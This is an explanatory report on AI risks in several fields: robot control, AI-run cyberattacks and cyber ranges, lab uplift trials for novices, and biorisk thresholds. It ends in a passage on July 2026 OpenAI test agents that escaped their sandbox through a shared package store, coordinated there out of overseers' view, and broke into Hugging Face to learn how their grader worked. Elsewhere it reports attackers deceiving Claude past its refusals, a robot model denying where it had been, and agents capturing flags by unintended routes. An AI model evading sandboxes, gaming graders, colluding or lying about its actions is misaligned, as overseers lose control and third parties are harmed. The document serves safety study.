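Almost all the occupations for which Stein found no agent tools involve physical work. A language model can do some physical work through a robot, but how much depends on the controls. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested models with several ways of controlling the same robots. When models had to direct a simulated robot arm movement by movement, the best model completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Models did far better when they could give general instructions to a separate neural network trained to move the robot.

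Speed was another obstacle. Controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, and the models took 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce each one. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the model produced each command, so their results for direct control are better than a real robot would achieve. Even with these pauses, no model could get a collapsed humanoid to stand up.

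*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported much better results on a different set of tasks. The benchmarking firm connected models to a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout.

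GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing a package. But in 90 attempts, the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

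This is far from a dependable household robot, but some harmful acts take less dexterity than loading a dishwasher. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on a test called RoboHarm, in which researchers gave three AI systems control of real two-armed robots and told them to carry out five hazardous tasks. The systems explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model rejecting one task.

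Controlling a robot can also change how a model behaves. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. When the situations were described in text, the models were nearly always safe and honest. When the models controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so these are not rates to expect in a home. Still, a model's good record in text is weak evidence of how it will behave when it controls a robot.

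## Cyberattack: test results and a campaign run largely by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, and over the next ten days it traced the activity to an espionage operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

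People chose the targets and built the software that coordinated the attacks. Copies of Claude then did most of the remaining work, from mapping a network to sorting stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign, such as whether to move from studying a network to attacking it and which data to take.

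The attackers relied mostly on open-source programs that security professionals use to test networks, such as scanners and password crackers. They connected these to Claude through MCP servers, and most of the code they wrote themselves was for these connections. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the attackers had to deceive it. They told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security company, and gave it small tasks that looked harmless on their own. This was misuse, because Claude was following its users' instructions.

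Claude made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It reported stolen passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers such mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside experts questioned how autonomous the operation was, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Anthropic and independent specialists both told CyberScoop that effective attacks of this kind still need skilled people (*China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the attackers had invented nothing new.

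These doubts are compatible with the 80% to 90% figure, which describes how the effort was divided. People did the other 10% to 20%, which included choosing the targets and authorising each escalation, and the rest would have achieved little without those steps. Anthropic also compares Claude's work with what a human team could do, but not with what the same group could have done using conventional automated tools. The case therefore shows that a model can do most of the work in a real intrusion, but not how much more the attackers could do with Claude than without it.

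### Speed as a separate factor

At the peak of the operation, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported the rate as thousands per second and corrected it a day later. The peak rate was probably a total across many copies, since a single stage of an attack took hours. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

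The number of AI copies an operation can run at once depends on how much human attention each one needs. If each copy needs ten minutes of a person's time for every four hours of work, one person could in principle supervise 24 copies. If each needed an hour, that person could supervise only four, even if the copies worked just as fast.

A faster attack also leaves defenders less time to respond. Suppose a security team needs two hours to investigate an alarm and disconnect the affected machines. That delay hardly matters if the intruder needs a week to get from the first machine to the valuable data, but the team will be too late if a different intruder needs only 90 minutes, even if that intruder is no more skilled than the first.

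But a fast attack is easier to notice. Anthropic eventually detected the 2025 operation because of its sustained activity, and banned the accounts. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines avoids that kind of detection, because no provider sees the requests.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on security, has since seen similar methods spread. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency noticed the increase from September 2026 and links it to widely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC says AI is making attackers faster and more persistent and lowering their costs, but none of the weaknesses they exploit are new.

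### When a low success rate is enough

An attacker who can run many copies does not need a reliable model. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 30 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 3% | 3% | 26% | 60% | 95% |
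| 10% | 10% | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% |

An attacker with a 3% chance of getting into any one organisation has a 60% chance of getting into at least one if it tries 30, about as many as the 2025 group tried.

Attempts are independent only if learning the result of one wouldn't change our estimate for the others. The 3% could be an average, with the agent always getting into three networks in every hundred and never into the other 97. In that case, if it attacks 30 networks picked at random, it still has about a 60% chance of getting into at least one. If it picks one network at random and attacks it 30 times, its chance stays at 3%. Repeated attempts therefore help a criminal who will take any victim more than a spy who wants a particular one.

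Attempts on different networks can also succeed or fail together. If all 30 organisations depend on the same product, and there is a 3% chance that the agent can break it, the attacker will probably get into none of them but might get into all 30. The expected number of victims is the same as with independent attempts, but the risk of a very large incident is much higher.

Detection also limits what an attacker can gain by trying repeatedly. Suppose each attempt on a network has a 3% chance of success, and each failure has a 20% chance of alerting the defenders, who then lock the attacker out permanently. In each round, the attacker gets in with probability 0.03 and is locked out with probability 0.97 × 0.2, or 0.194. The chance of ever getting in is therefore 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.194), or about 13%, even if the attacker can run unlimited copies of the AI.

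### Single challenges

The simplest way to test a model's cyber skill is to set it a self-contained exercise in which it must find and exploit a weakness in one system. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the AI Security Institute, uses the institute's collection of these exercises to estimate time horizons, much as METR does for software. It mainly reports the horizon at 80% success, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon under these conditions is 16 minutes.

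In November 2025 the Institute estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, which raises the implied growth from almost threefold a year to nearly sixfold. The later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. METR's software results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over a similar period, which makes the estimate more credible.

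Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. The Institute could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend. Its tasks, the longest of which takes 12 hours, are now too easy to measure the best models well, and it has few human timings for the longest tasks.

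Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found a similar limit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% on individual challenges both in simulated network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 94% and 85% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But on challenges in avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. The ability to avoid detection appears to have improved much less than the ability to break in, although these are averages over Irregular's particular challenges.

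### Simulated networks

A model that can solve single challenges may still be unable to carry out an intrusion, which also requires working out which weaknesses matter and applying what it learned in one place to another. The Institute tests this on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model must complete a whole attack. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

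*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on these two ranges. Their performance rose *log-linearly* with the computing budget, which means each doubling added roughly the same progress. Going from 10 million to 20 million tokens would help about as much as going from 50 million to 100 million. The researchers saw no plateau, and the Institute expects models to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, the most it has allowed on these ranges.

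Recent models benefit most from larger budgets. A test with a small budget can therefore make a new model look closer to its predecessor than it is. It can also understate the danger from a wealthy attacker, who can buy a better result without knowing more about hacking.

In December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a harder range it had built in consultation with the NCSC. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

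| Range | Type of network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Company with stronger controls | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of reliability on this range. If the true success rate were below 78%, a perfect record would occur less than 5% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At that pace, an attack that began at midnight would finish before most offices opened. At that price, 100 runs would cost $5,000, so the repeated attempts in the table above are realistic.

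### What the test networks leave out

A setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start on Zero Energy, as Thesis9 also notes. The test ran with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the result measures the model's capability rather than what a member of the public could get it to do. Attackers would first have to defeat those safeguards, as the 2025 group did with Claude's.

The simulation also had no security team watching. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute said that its ranges at the time lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alerts. The attacks also began after the intruder had gained initial access, which can be a large part of the work in a real case. Models on such ranges don't need to avoid detection, and evasion was the skill on which Astra barely improved in Irregular's test, so ranges without defenders probably overstate the newest models'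 abilities.

Many small organisations have no security team on duty at night either, so the simulation may be quite realistic for them. The results are less informative about banks or defence ministries. Irregular found that Astra could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but could not break into fully hardened ones.

OODA Loop reports that OpenAI nevertheless gave Astra its highest cyber rating, "Critical", which no earlier model had received. A model earns that rating if it can, without human help, build working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. This rating is hard to reconcile with Irregular's finding. Irregular may have used a stricter standard for "fully hardened", or OpenAI may have elicited more of the model's capability.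 Comparing the two judgments requires a precise definition of "hardened".

### Can developers hold one skill down?

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data before releasing it as an open-weight model in autumn 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 33.3%.

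Comparing the first two versions isolates the effect of the cuts fairly well. The share of tasks the model failed doubled with the cuts, from 9.5% to 19%. But its score still rose by nearly 48 points over Kimi K3, about five-sixths of the 57 points it would have risen without them.

A likely reason is that attacking software draws on general skills. To exploit a flaw, a model has to understand unfamiliar code, form a theory about how it fails and test that theory, just as it does when repairing a program. K3.1 Pro's score on a long-task coding benchmark rose at the same time, from about 56% to 61%, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

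The experiment is weaker evidence of what a more thorough removal could achieve. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, so the new model presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about attacks. Filtering the data from the beginning might suppress the skill more, though the model could still work some of it out from ordinary programming. Moonshot does not report how the version trained without the cuts performed on coding, so we don't know whether the cuts reduced general ability.

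An outside test suggests that what remains is substantial. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security measures. Mythos 5 was at the frontier in June 2026, about four months before K3.1 Pro came out. Neither model completed the Institute's hardest range. According to The Decoder, the earlier Kimi K3 had trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American test, and its safeguards had not blocked attack work.

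Moonshot cannot recall an open-weight model, and anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards or train it further, possibly on the material Moonshot left out. Leaving data out of training is still more robust than teaching a model to refuse, because someone has to rebuild the missing skill instead of just unlocking it, but in this case little of the skill was missing.

### AI on the defenders' side

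AI's skill at finding software flaws can help the people who maintain the software as well as attackers. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The volunteers and companies behind Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Horne as saying that AI lets defenders find and fix flaws "faster than ever". Anthropic's investigators also used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the 2025 campaign.

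Patches help only once someone installs them. Until then, they can guide attackers, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed. If AI doubles the number of patches but a hospital can test and install only as many as before, its backlog of known weaknesses will grow.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI will help attackers more for now because defenders cannot use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Mistakes do hurt defenders much more. An attacker whose agent crashes a server moves on to another victim, but a defender's agent that shuts down the wrong server does the damage an attacker would have done, much as the Cursor agent did when it deleted PocketOS's database. A cautious organisation will therefore have a person supervise its agents and give up some of the speed it needs.

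The evidence on whether attackers or defenders are ahead is mixed. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, and officials had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. At the start of November, officials still had not seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws found. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. These statements can all be true, since attackers may use AI in a growing share of attacks before the total rises. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will change attackers' speed, scale and efficiency much more than their goals.

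### The Binance theft

In the largest theft of 2026, the attackers relied very little on AI. In late October, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to Binance, the operation began in June, and the hackers used a fake job interview to compromise an engineer's computer.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only one step of the hack was new. On 20 October the hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers. "The new thing here is not that the attacker had AI," Segal said. "It is that the victim did." The other steps, such as reusing passwords and exploiting an overly broad permission, were familiar, and in Segal's view none of them required an AI model.

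The hackers may still have used AI in ways that left no trace, such as to write convincing messages. But Segal claims only that they did not need it. The timetable supports this, since they spent more than four months on the operation and so were not relying on speed.

None of the tests described above would have warned of this. They measure what a model can do for an attacker, whereas the Binance hackers benefited from the access the company had given its own AI tool. An internal assistant usually has the accounts and connections it needs for its work, and an intruder who gains control of it can use them too. To know its exposure, a company would have to list those permissions, even if the assistant ran on a weak model.

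Segal advises engineers to run unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine and never on a work computer. He also suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such a mistake, because an employee who fell for a fake interview would have to admit to looking for another job.

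## Biology: a laboratory trial with 153 novices

An AI agent can carry out a cyberattack entirely on computers, but making a biological weapon also requires someone to obtain materials and equipment and do delicate work by hand. AI models have broad knowledge of biology and outperform experts on some written tests of it. How much danger this adds depends partly on whether a lack of knowledge was holding the person back.

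### From exam questions to the laboratory

The easiest way to test a model's knowledge of biology is to ask it questions. The Virology Capabilities Test contains questions about practical problems in virus research, some of which involve images. According to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's safety tests, models scored between 40% and 57% on it, with Claude Mythos Preview highest. Developers can repeat such a test on each new model. But experts write the questions in technical language, and a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

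Written-plan trials test people using a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Comparing the groups gives an estimate of uplift, but in groups this small, one or two strong participants can change the result. A plan that graders rate highly may also fail in practice.

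In a simulated scenario, a team works through a whole fictional project, such as responding to an engineered disease. This tests whether a model helps people choose between approaches and combine many steps. Nobody builds anything, so the result depends on the graders' judgment.

Only laboratory trials test whether people can do the physical work. They are slow and expensive, and for safety they must use harmless substitutes for the dangerous task.

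### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In summer 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks' experience with the relevant laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. All received four hours of training in using AI.

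The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks resembled parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. For each task, they received a goal but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Hong and colleagues used non-hazardous materials and kept the tasks separate, so that nobody made anything dangerous.

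The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers registered their main outcome in advance. The researchers lowered the standard for virus production after the study ended, but before learning who was in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was among the funders. It advised on the design but had no authority over it.

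The main outcome was whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI and five without it succeeded.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
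| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference. Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant.

The strongest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. If AI had no effect, a difference this large in its favour would still occur about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant, with 80% succeeding with AI and 63% without it. But this was one of several comparisons, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for the greater chance that at least one would look significant by luck. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

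AI seems to have helped people get further even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones. In a statistical model of how far people got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

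Usage records suggest why AI did not help more. Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI requested materials for that task sooner, but requested the correct ones at about the same rate as people without it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone perform a physical technique teaches it better than reading about it.

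Participants may also not have used the models as effectively as they could have. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

### What the null result can rule out

The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of people without AI and 40% of those with it to complete the three central tasks. Subject experts and experienced forecasters expected 12% without AI and 27% with it. The tasks proved much harder than expected, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, though it had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

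The interval for the main outcome is therefore wide. The data are compatible with effects ranging from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. They are hard to reconcile with a much larger benefit for similar people using these models under these conditions.

To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability of any benefit. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the analysis they had registered in advance. Still, a modest benefit fits the partial progress better than no benefit.

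A trial of this size also cannot measure changes in very rare successes, which matter a great deal for catastrophic misuse. If one novice in a thousand could complete a harder project without AI, and one in a hundred could with it, there would still be a 46% chance that none of 77 people with AI succeeded, despite the tenfold uplift.

The trial also tested models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology-specific systems make fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, which was one of the main weaknesses in the DNA task. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. On the other hand, the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. A novice working alone would have to do both, so the success rates in the table probably overstate what such a person could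 do.

### A 4.7-fold gain on paper

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) seems to point the other way. The Institute found that novices with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recreating a virus, compared with novices who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes this as making success "almost five times more likely", but odds and probabilities are different. If p₀ is the success rate without AI and p₁ the rate with it, the odds ratio is

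$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

If 10% of novices could write a feasible protocol without AI, an odds ratio of 4.7 would raise the figure to 34%, or 3.4 times as many. If 50% could, the figure would rise to 82%, or only 1.6 times as many. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates only when success without AI is rare.

The gain is still large, but the main outcome of the Boston trial showed nothing like it. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the three central tasks by 4.7, about 19 of the 77 people would have completed them, but only four did.

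Both results can be true because writing a protocol is only part of the work. A better protocol helps little if the person contaminates the cells or cannot tell that the cells are dying. The Boston participants without AI also had eight weeks to correct a poor plan, watch videos and try again, so the early advantage of planning with a model may have mattered less by the end. The two studies differed in participants, tasks and models, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the difference between planning and doing.

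Transformer also reports that the Institute's internal studies found novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. Their success does not by itself show that AI helped. In the Boston trial, more than half the people without AI managed to grow cells, a task Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor.

### Different actors lack different things

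As in Musheno's uranium enrichment example, a model's explanations cannot supply everything a novice lacks. In biology, a novice also needs materials, a laboratory and practice. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A trained team in one of these programmes might benefit most from using a model to save time or to replace a specialist it cannot recruit.

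Trained people are also better at using a model's advice. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge its recommendations were more likely to catch its errors, while others kept them in their work. Hong and colleagues suspect that novices also struggle to catch a model's errors. If so, the same model could give an expert more uplift than a beginner, even though the beginner has more to learn.

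Scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used specialised AI models to design whole genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 produced viable viruses. Experts carried out every stage of the work, so it gives an idea of what experts can do but is not evidence that a novice could do the same.

The need for physical work also limits a misaligned agent, which would have to persuade or pay people to do it, or gain control of suitable machines. A general-purpose robot that struggles to load a dishwasher is a poor substitute for a technician. Specialised laboratory automation could be more useful, and Hong and colleagues caution that their result does not cover models connected to such equipment.

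### How Anthropic reached its verdicts

Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop new weapons of this kind.

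Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 designation is a precaution. Anthropic says in its report on Mythos 5.1 that it is difficult to be fully confident that a model passes CB-1, so it assumes that its most capable models do and applies the corresponding safeguards. The Boston trial could not settle whether they pass, because it used older models and could not rule out a benefit large enough to matter.

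For CB-2, Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The verdict on Opus 5.5 therefore depends heavily on the earlier tests.

In one of those tests, specialists developed catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated its uplift on a scale from 0 (no better than a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. No specialist gave it a 4, although they rated most of the scenarios as largely feasible.

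In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to design a defence against a fictional engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using AI. Two of the biologists specialised in plant diseases, and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' submissions from the generalists'. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

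This second result suggests that the model can replace a good deal of specialist knowledge. Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 because it rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and was badly calibrated about technical details. It also made mistakes that took significant expertise to catch. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that the verdict depends mostly on tests with human participants. These tests capture more of the real work than automated ones, but they involve few people and a lot of judgment.

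The margin below CB-2 may be small. Anthropic called the verdict for Claude Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also updated its definition of CB-2 between its last two risk reports, so verdicts before and after the change may not be directly comparable.

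In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a new set of 16-hour exercises. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In an exercise on bacteriophages, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how novel its ideas were.

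Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but wants Anthropic to explain what higher number would have changed it. One measure nearly doubled in seven weeks while another stayed low, and it is unclear how much either would have to rise to change the verdict. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. For instance, someone could find a way around the models' current weaknesses, and small improvements over previous models would give little warning of that.

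This is a serious problem for a threshold that depends on a model's remaining weaknesses, because a better scaffold, or a second model that checks the first one's judgment, might remove a weakness without a new release to trigger more tests. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on which bottlenecks a model has reduced. Anthropic has already restricted access to some of Mythos 5.1's biology abilities, even though it judged that the model fell short of CB-2. Defined levels would make it clearer in advance which test results should lead to such restrictions.

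## Agents that left their test environment: OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

Between 8 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI had set them hacking exercises, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to find out how a program would mark their answers.

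Most of the public evidence comes from two reports of 26 August. In one, OpenAI describes its own systems and its response. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines what the agents did and wrote between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

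### The test

The exercises came from *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 898 tasks that use real flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel and the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The agent receives a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it. Triggering the flaw may only crash the program, and the agent has to build an exploit that makes the program run the attacker's commands. To prove success, the agent submits a *flag*, a secret string that it should be able to read only by breaking in.

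An agent might capture the flag without using the intended flaw, so Wang and colleagues added a second check. An AI judge reads the transcript, the record of what the agent did, and decides whether the agent used that flaw. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 of them through the intended flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210, with 120 through the intended flaw. In a few runs, the agent decided that the intended flaw was useless and looked for a different way in.

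Wang and colleagues ran these tests with the companies' misuse filters switched off. When they switched OpenAI's filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit, and in 88% of runs the filters stopped it before it used any tools. OpenAI therefore also ran ExploitGym without the filters, to measure the most its models could do.

The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection. They sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them all access to the same package store, an internal server that fetches and keeps copies of public programs.

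Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. It is hard to tell whether a flaw can lead to a working attack, and Wang and colleagues did not have a known solution for every task. According to Wijk and colleagues, Wang's team estimates that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended route. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. OpenAI's figure may be lower partly because it did not use the AI judge, so it would have counted a flag captured through some other flaw as a solution.

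### Two months of warnings

The trouble began in training, when agents were given tasks that depended on files they could not reach. On 12 May an agent left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and came to use the store as a message board.

| Date | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving each other notes in the package store | No response recorded |
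| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access at about this time |
| 26 June | Took administrator control of the store during an ExploitGym run | No response recorded that day |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | Staff traced an alert to the run and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff found the takeover and shut the store down |
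| 6–7 July | Lost their old message board | OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the known flaw and resumed testing |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a mixture of signs that OpenAI missed and signs that it failed to act on. The alert of 27 June was of the second kind. The staff who investigated it knew that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to get around network limits, but they let the run continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the messages at the time.

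The rebuild erased the messages and fixed one flaw, but less than two days later agents used another flaw to reach the internet again. OpenAI had also trained its internal research model during the weeks the earlier message board existed, so the model kept what it had learned from using the board even after the board was erased.

### From a message board to Hugging Face

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some with budgets large enough for them to run for days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack used the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

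Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in the package store. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

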